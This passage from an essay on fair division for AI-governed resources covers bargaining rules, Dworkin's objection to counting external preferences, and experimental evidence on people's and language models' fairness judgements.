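The jump from nothing to $99 trillion depends on the assumption that people value each extra dollar of private goods, or of the shared good, as much as the last. Forethought also tried utility functions with diminishing returns to both. With functions of the form $x_i^a + kg^b$, where $a$ and $b$ are between 0 and 1, the shared good gets the least money when many people act separately, more when one person owns everything, and the most when many people coordinate. A single owner gives more than separate owners do because one person runs out of good private uses for money sooner than billions of people do.

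Equal owners who coordinate don't always give more to a shared good than a single owner would. Suppose there is $100 trillion in total, and everyone would rather keep their first $5,000 than give it to any shared good, even with matching, but has no private use for the rest. Ten billion equal owners then leave $50 trillion for the shared good, and a single owner leaves nearly $100 trillion. But the single owner's arrangement leaves everybody else with nothing to live on, so funding for the shared good is a poor measure of which arrangement is better.

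People today often seem to give a fixed fraction of their income whatever it achieves. Forethought says that if they keep doing this, coordination won't change what they spend. But that prediction assumes that people ignore what others give. Suppose each person has $10,000 and utility $0.9\ln x_i + 0.1\ln g$, where $x_i$ is what they spend on themselves and $g is the total everyone gives. A lone donor would give a tenth of their money. If ten billion such people acted separately, each would count on the others to give, and together they would give only about $1,100, compared with $10 trillion if they coordinated.

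The model also assumes that everyone wants the same shared good. A nationalist who values benefits to their country a hundred times as much as benefits to the world would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people, because $100 \times 1$ billion is more than 10 billion. Forethought doubts, in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), that reflection will bring people's values together. Much of today's agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who want to maximise pleasure and people who want to satisfy preferences may want very different worlds. A group could also coordinate on something terrible, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

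### Spite and kindness

A method that lets an AI count a person's wish for strangers to be happy also lets it count a wish for others to do badly. Suppose Mira and Tom each value their own hours in proportion to how many they get, and both get nothing without a deal. Tom also cares how many hours Mira gets. The table shows how many hours Tom gets.

| Value to Tom of each of Mira's hours | Equal division | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
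|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (he resents her) | 5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0 (he doesn't care) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 (he wishes her well) | 5 | 0 | 3.3 |

Both bargaining rules reward Tom for spite and penalise him for kindness. When he wishes Mira well, the Nash solution gives her the whole day, which leaves him with a utility of 5 instead of the 7.5 he would get from an even split. If bargaining starts from five hours each, neither attitude changes the division, because moving an hour in either direction would make one of them worse off.

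Dworkin gave a reason for leaving such wishes out. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished people's personal preferences, about what they themselves have or do, from their external preferences, about what others have or do. He argued that a utilitarian who counts external preferences counts some people twice. If Tom wishes Mira well, her project has his support as well as her own, and if he despises her, his contempt counts against it. Her share then depends on how other people regard her, which Dworkin thought incompatible with treating her as an equal.

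Dworkin made a related point against equality of welfare in *What Is Equality?* A bigot might be miserable because people of another race have fair shares, and equality of welfare would give him extra resources to make up for it. Dworkin also thought it odd that society should owe someone compensation because they had hoped for life on Mars and there was none.

The charge of double counting is disputable, because Tom's wish and Mira's are separate, just as two people can vote for the same candidate without either voting twice. But Dworkin's concern about equal treatment doesn't depend on whether any wish is counted twice. In the table, Mira's hours under Nash range from 3.3 to 10, although nothing about her changes.

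Dworkin excludes external preferences only when deciding how large people's shares should be. People may then spend their shares on others' behalf, give them away or trade them for changes in how others live. This is less drastic than banning all external preferences, which would exclude the woman's concern for wild animals as well as the bigot's wishes. Similarly, the two-round design for private utopias has the AI first remove wishes about other people's lives and later bring them back for trading. *The technology of liberalism* describes a broader ideal of this kind, "to each their own sphere of freedom", and contrasts it with maximising welfare.

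We can calculate how hostile someone must be to lose from an equal division. Suppose Tom's utility is his own share minus $s$ times Mira's, and both shares grow from 0.001 to 0.5. His utility then goes from $0.001(1-s)$ to $0.5(1-s)$, so he loses only if $s$ is above 1, meaning he minds her gains more than he enjoys his own. In an early exchange about dividing the universe equally, a critic suggested that an altruist might lose too, if selfish people far outnumbered the altruists prepared to punish them. The proposer answered that the losers would be people who care above all about punishing others, and did not believe that any human is like that.

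This is plausible if the resentment has one target. But if Tom resents a thousand people, he loses whenever $s$ is above a thousandth. Someone who mildly resents a whole nation could therefore be worse off, though it is hard to see why the nation should compensate him.

### What may owners do with their shares?

Equal shares protect only the people who hold them. An owner could create new people in his part of the universe and torture them, and they would have nothing to offer him in return for stopping. A bargain among people alive today would protect those new people only as much as the bargainers cared about them.

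Suppose giving up the torture would be as bad for this owner as losing a fifth of his share, and 99 other owners would each give up to a hundredth of theirs to stop him. If he would go ahead without an agreement, the Nash solution is for the 99 to give him a total of about 0.208 of a share. If the torture would be banned without an agreement, he stops and gets nothing in return. The torture ends either way, but most people would object to compensating him, and each of the 99 would prefer that the others do it.

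*AI 2040* takes the second approach, with universal bans on slavery and torture. UmamiCuboid, the commenter who doubted that many people would sell their galaxies, thinks such laws are poorly defined and nowhere near enough. A defender of the plan suggests adding a right to leave, and admits that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write. He also floats a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

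UmamiCuboid rejects the broader idea that it is best to live and let live. They cite the withdrawal of American forces from Afghanistan, which they call obviously terrible for the country's women. They also expect dogmatic owners to stay dogmatic by default, since fundamentalist groups often discourage members from questioning their faith. They would prefer to hand decisions to a well-aligned superintelligence and promise living people only as much of the universe as politics requires. They doubt that politics would require promising them all of it.

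A ban can protect people whom an owner would abuse, but it can't do much about an owner who fills a galaxy with monuments to his god and harms nobody, which UmamiCuboid would count as an enormous loss of possible value. Preventing that would mean telling owners which projects are worthwhile, which equal shares were supposed to make unnecessary. I think the complaint about abuse is much stronger than the one about lost value, because the victims of abuse never agreed to the division and have no shares of their own.

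Another critic worries that if a deal between governments gave China a fraction of space to use as it liked, a dictator might end up ruling something like $10^{52}$ future people. Giving shares to individual citizens instead would reduce this danger, provided that governments couldn't take them away.

*AI 2040* leaves the exact definition of torture to advanced AI. The questions in its supplement include what makes an experience negative, and whether it matters that a painful experience is necessary for a very good life. A critic asked why people wouldn't let the same AI work out the rest of moral philosophy before they negotiate over space. One of the scenario's creators replied that relying on AI in this way is basically right, but that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

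Forethought would have each probe's AI enforce a code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. These bans would need close enforcement, because an owner could torture simulated people inside an ordinary-looking computer. The AI could tolerate a few people dodging taxes that fund moral public goods, but it would have to be extremely reliable at preventing anything that might destroy the universe. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while one that is too narrow would let cruel owners find ways around it. If all these AIs shared a flaw, no colony would be strong enough to resist them.

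## What do people choose when they are asked to divide?

People who have to live with an AI's decisions may resist a division they think is unfair, even if the arguments for it are good. Researchers have asked people to judge how others should share things, and also paid people to bargain for themselves.

### Needs, tastes and beliefs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave their fruit problem to applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980, most of them Israelis aged 18 to 23. Each applicant got one version at the end of the entrance exam and had five minutes to choose the most just of five listed divisions. They could also write in their own, but hardly anyone did.

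Three versions used the same numbers, and in each one Smith gets whatever fruit Jones doesn't. In the medical version (163 respondents), Jones's body can use only grapefruits, while Smith's can use both grapefruits and avocados. In the taste version (122 respondents), Jones detests avocados but would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruits, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either fruit. In the belief version (145 respondents), Jones thinks only grapefruits contain the vitamin, Smith thinks both fruits do, and nobody knows who is right.

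| What Jones gets | Rules that give this division | Need | Taste | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruits and 6 avocados | Identical split | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruits | Bargaining over the grapefruits alone | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruits | Kalai-Smorodinsky from nothing; equal benefit | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruits | Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky from an equal split | 8% | 24% | 4% |
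| 12 grapefruits | Equal-income market; Nash from nothing; largest total benefit | 2% | 35% | 7% |

Hardly anyone chose the market's division when the fruit met a medical need, but it was the most popular choice when the fruit was a matter of taste. Every rule in the table gives the same division in both versions, because the numbers are the same.

The 82% who gave Jones eight grapefruits could have been following the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule or giving both men the same amount of the vitamin. The two rules give different divisions when Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit, so Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave that version to another 146 people to find out which rule people were following. They changed the taste version in the same way for 102 people, so that Smith would pay only 20 cents a pound.

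| What Jones gets | Rules that give this division | Need | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruits and 6 avocados | Identical split | 4% | 12% |
| 4 grapefruits | Equal benefit | 82% | 6% |
| 6 grapefruits | Bargaining over the grapefruits alone | 4% | 7% |
| 8 grapefruits | Kalai-Smorodinsky from nothing | 7% | 28% |
| 12 grapefruits | Equal-income market; Nash from nothing; largest total benefit | 3% | 47% |

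Most people therefore made up for Smith's poor metabolism, but very few made up for his weaker liking for fruit. This fits Dworkin's view that a handicap gives someone a claim on others but a taste doesn't. However, the result is only indirect evidence about expensive tastes. Smith would pay little for fruit, so people may have thought he didn't care much about it, whereas Louis would presumably pay a great deal for his plovers' eggs. A better test would describe someone who cares as much as anyone else but needs more to be satisfied.

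It is also unclear whether Smith's weaker liking made people want to give him less. The share who gave Jones all 12 grapefruits rose from 35% to 47%, but the second list left out the division that gave him nine, which 24% had chosen from the first list. Some people who would have chosen that division may have given him all 12 instead.

These last two versions compare the equal-income market with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule more directly than the other experiments here do. The market did better for tastes, and both did badly for needs. However, people who chose 12 grapefruits might have been following the Nash solution or trying to produce the largest total benefit. To test the market against the Nash solution, researchers could describe two people who differ only in how they feel about gambles, as Mira and Tom do. Participants would then decide whether Mira should lose 1.7 hours for being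 cautious. They would also need to judge the procedures themselves, since Yaari and Bar-Hillel's applicants saw only finished divisions and no auction or negotiation.

Even for medical needs, support for equal benefit fell when it required one person to lose far more than the other gained. In another version, Smith gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, so equal benefit leaves Jones with two grapefruits. Jones then gets 400 milligrams less than he would with six grapefruits, and Smith gets 36 more. Of 52 people, 38% still chose equal benefit, and 27% gave Jones six grapefruits. The drop in support resembles Williams's worry about giving the worst-off absolute priority, though the sample was small.

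### When people disagree about the facts

In the belief version, about half the applicants gave Jones eight grapefruits, so that each man would get 800 milligrams by his own estimate. But each would believe that the other was getting only 400. Yaari and Bar-Hillel found the same preference among 44 economists and graduate students, who had several weeks to think about it.

The third of respondents who chose identical bundles have a good argument. Whatever the fruit really contains, it contains the same for both men, so their beliefs don't give either of them a stronger claim. But both men would prefer another division, such as nine grapefruits for Jones and everything else for Smith. Yaari and Bar-Hillel suggest that a moral person might refuse this exchange, since Jones would think it cut Smith's intake from 600 milligrams to 300, and Smith would think it cut Jones's from 600 to 450. But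 then each man would be protecting the other from a belief he considers foolish, and the other may resent that.

To avoid this complication, they asked 62 people at lectures and seminars about a will. A man has left $1,000, and his friend must divide it between two sons who aren't on speaking terms. One son is certain that the estate is worth $1,200, the other is certain that it is worth $800, and neither will learn what his brother gets. If the friend gives the first son $600 and the second $400, each will think he got half. Of those asked, 52% preferred $500 each and 48% preferred $600 and $400. An AI whose users disagree about facts would face the same choice between treating them equally and giving each user what that user believes is an equal share.

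### The same utilities from different fruit

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also tested whether people care only about the benefits that Jones and Smith get. In their test, 110 people answered a new medical problem in which Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruits but can absorb it only with half as much of a second vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the second vitamin. The combinations of benefits that the two men can get are exactly the same as in the first medical version, so a rule that uses only utilities must give them the same benefits in both.

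| Jones's benefit | Smith's benefit | First medical version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 8% | 2% |
| 600 | 900 | 0% | 23% |
| 800 | 800 | 82% | 37% |
| 900 | 750 | 8% | Not offered |
| 1,200 | 600 | 2% | 38% |

The change probably happened because people looked at how the men would share the fruit they both need. In the new version, Jones and Smith reach 1,200 and 600 if they split the avocados equally and Jones takes the grapefruits, which are useless to Smith. In the first version, the same result requires Jones to take every grapefruit, even though Smith could use them. This supports Roemer's complaint that bargaining theory ignores facts that matter to justice. It doesn't show that people were thinking like buyers in a market, because the equal-income market gives 1,200 and 600 in both versions.

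The setting may have influenced some of these results. Applicants sitting an exam might have looked for a correct answer, and the vitamin problems listed how much each man would get, which made equal amounts easy to spot. But economists in Israel and the United States and people in relaxed lecture audiences answered the first medical version in almost the same way as the applicants.

### Bargaining for lottery tickets

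People may behave differently when they bargain for themselves. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes an experiment from their 1979 paper in which pairs of strangers bargained over lottery tickets by computer message. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal cash prize. If the two didn't agree before time ran out, neither won anything.

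The tickets let Roth and Malouf know the players' utilities without knowing how much each player valued money. Suppose winning the prize has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. A 40% chance of the prize then has a utility of 0.4, whether the prize is $1 or $100. Changing the prizes therefore doesn't change the feasible set, and the Nash solution gives each player half the tickets whatever the prizes are and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

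In some games, player 2 could have at most 60% of the tickets. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then gives player 1 62.5% and player 2 37.5%. The table compares player 1's average lead over player 2, in percentage points, with the lead each rule predicts. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prize, and in 11 pairs, each player knew both prizes.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Player 2's limit | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal expected money | Result, own prize known | Result, both prizes known |
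|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 0 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 | −2.5 | 34.6 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 50 | 2.5 | 21.6 |

When players knew only their own prizes, they split the tickets almost equally, as the Nash solution predicts. When they knew both prizes and there was no limit, player 1, who had the smaller prize, got about 67% of the tickets. Player 1's tickets were then worth 84 cents on average, and player 2's were worth $1.23. A split of 75% to player 1 and 25% to player 2 would have made each player's tickets worth 94 cents.

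The games with equal prizes and a limit of 60% count against Kalai-Smorodinsky as a prediction. Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen got the same result in an earlier face-to-face experiment. They asked ten pairs of students to divide a dollar and limited one student in each pair to at most 60 cents. All ten pairs split the dollar equally.

But players who split things equally may not be following Nash either. Roth and Malouf tested this by having pairs divide chips they could exchange for cash. In some games, each chip given to player 2 left two fewer for player 1, so player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. If the players valued these small sums in proportion to their size, both bargaining rules would give them 75 and 37.5 chips. Players who knew only what their own chips were worth still tended to take 50 each. They seem to have equalised the only quantity they could both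 see, which violates scale invariance.

When both players knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much as player 1's, the average split fell roughly halfway between equal chips and equal money.

### Who needs to know?

Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, describe two follow-ups with the psychologist Keith Murnighan. In one, players learned how many chips the other's prize contained but not what the chips were worth. They split the lottery tickets about equally, even when one prize contained more chips. Players could have cited the unequal chips to argue for more tickets, as they had cited unequal money, but that argument apparently had little effect.

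The other follow-up, *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982), gave one player a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and varied which players knew both amounts. The division depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew them. That makes sense if players ask for equal money only when it would help them, since the $20 player had no reason to ask for it.

The pairs failed to agree most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither player could be sure what the other knew, according to *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. They failed 33% of the time in that case, compared with 19% when the $20 player knew that the $5 player knew both prizes. Perhaps a $20 player who doesn't know whether the other player is informed suspects that a demand for more tickets is a bluff.

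Roth and Schoumaker suspected that information about prizes mattered because it changed what players expected each other to accept. In their experiment, one player in each pair had a $40 prize and the other had a $10 prize. Many players spent their first 15 games against a computer program that they thought was a person. These games got some groups used to splitting the lottery tickets evenly and others used to giving the $10 player about 80% of them. The players then bargained with others from the same group and could see how their opponents had done in recent games. Groups with different expectations ended up with different shares, although the prizes and rules were the same.

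Bargaining results are weak evidence of what people consider fair, since someone may accept a 20% share only because they expect the other player to refuse anything else.

### Adding gains or multiplying them

More recently, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to advise an imaginary health department. Each person compared three proposals that would help three equally large groups, for example by cutting travel times or adding years of life, and chose the "best compromise" between the groups. In one case, shown below, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit.

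| Proposal | Group 1 saves | Group 2 saves | Group 3 saves | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest total, but the third has the largest product and is the Nash solution if the groups save nothing without a deal. In cases like this, where the two rules pick out different proposals, 54% of answers favoured the Nash product and 17% favoured the total. When people also saw charts of the proposals, support for the Nash product rose to between 67% and 76%. It was highest with a chart that showed the totals as areas, even though that chart should have increased support for the total.

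The charts made a difference partly because the numbers alone were hard to follow. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of people without charts chose it, not much more than the third expected from guessing.

The wording may have favored the Nash product, since "compromise" suggests that everyone should get something. Asking which proposal was best or fairest might have produced different answers. The example above also doesn't distinguish Nash from Kalai-Smorodinsky. The third proposal gives group 1 its maximum and the others about half of theirs, so a version of Kalai-Smorodinsky that maximizes the smallest fraction would choose it too. And the groups had no resources to own or trade, so the experiment couldn't test an equal-income market.

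The Nash product can be seen as one point on a scale of aversion to inequality. With $u_i$ for group $i$'s gain, a family of rules that Moore and colleagues take from the economist Hervé Moulin chooses the outcome with the largest value of

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the total. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it ranks outcomes as the product does. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the smallest gain matters.

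Moore and colleagues found that people also preferred the Nash product to a rule based only on the smallest gain. This seems to conflict with the medical fruit problem, where any $\alpha$ up to 1 gives Jones all 12 grapefruits and $\alpha = 2$ still gives him 9.9. The 82% who gave him eight were more averse to inequality than the Nash solution implies. People may protect whoever is worst off until the others would have to give up too much, as happened when Smith could get only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit.

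Adding and multiplying often give the same result. In a set of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a project in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare, the two rules gave different results in 0.7% of cases. When Moore and colleagues generated proposals at random, the results differed in 17% of cases.

### How language models divide

Moore and colleagues put the same questions to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But in the simpler set of cases, when both rules agreed on a proposal, it reliably did better than guessing only if the researchers described the Nash calculation alone. Smaller models were closer to guessing throughout. All these models are now several generations out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current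 systems.

In 2025 Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna tested newer models on dividing goods, using standards that included the envy test and the position of the worst-off person. The models' divisions often differed from the ones people prefer, and the models failed to use money to even out unequal bundles. Some did much better when they could pick from a list of divisions than when they had to produce one. So a model that can recognise a fair division may still be bad at finding one, which is a reason to have it run an explicit procedure rather than ask it what seems fair.

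### How much should popular judgement count?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel defend their use of surveys by appealing to reflective equilibrium, Rawls's idea that we should adjust our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. They would start from axioms, work out which rule follows, and revise the axioms if people found the results clearly unjust. But they accept that at some point we may have to keep a good theory and reject the judgements that conflict with it.

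A majority can be wrong about fairness, particularly when people have five minutes to think and nothing at stake. Still, if only 2% of people choose a rule's answer to a simple medical case, the rule's defenders should be able to explain why so few do. Dworkin could say that Smith's poor metabolism is a lack of resources, so Smith should get compensation before any auction. On that view, the medical result counts against an auction without that compensation, but not against Dworkin's whole theory.

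Roemer's objection to hypothetical insurance applies to this defence. Buyers who cared only about their average intake of the vitamin would give Jones all the grapefruits, and only very cautious buyers would choose the equal intakes that most applicants preferred.

Popular judgement also matters in practice because people are more likely to cooperate with an AI whose decisions they accept. But Israeli applicants, American students and American survey-takers don't represent everyone it would serve. And if the AI followed the applicants' judgements, it would have to decide which requests are needs and which are tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel point out that the distinction is often unclear, as with Dworkin's sculptor who works in costly materials. People would also have a reason to describe their tastes as needs.
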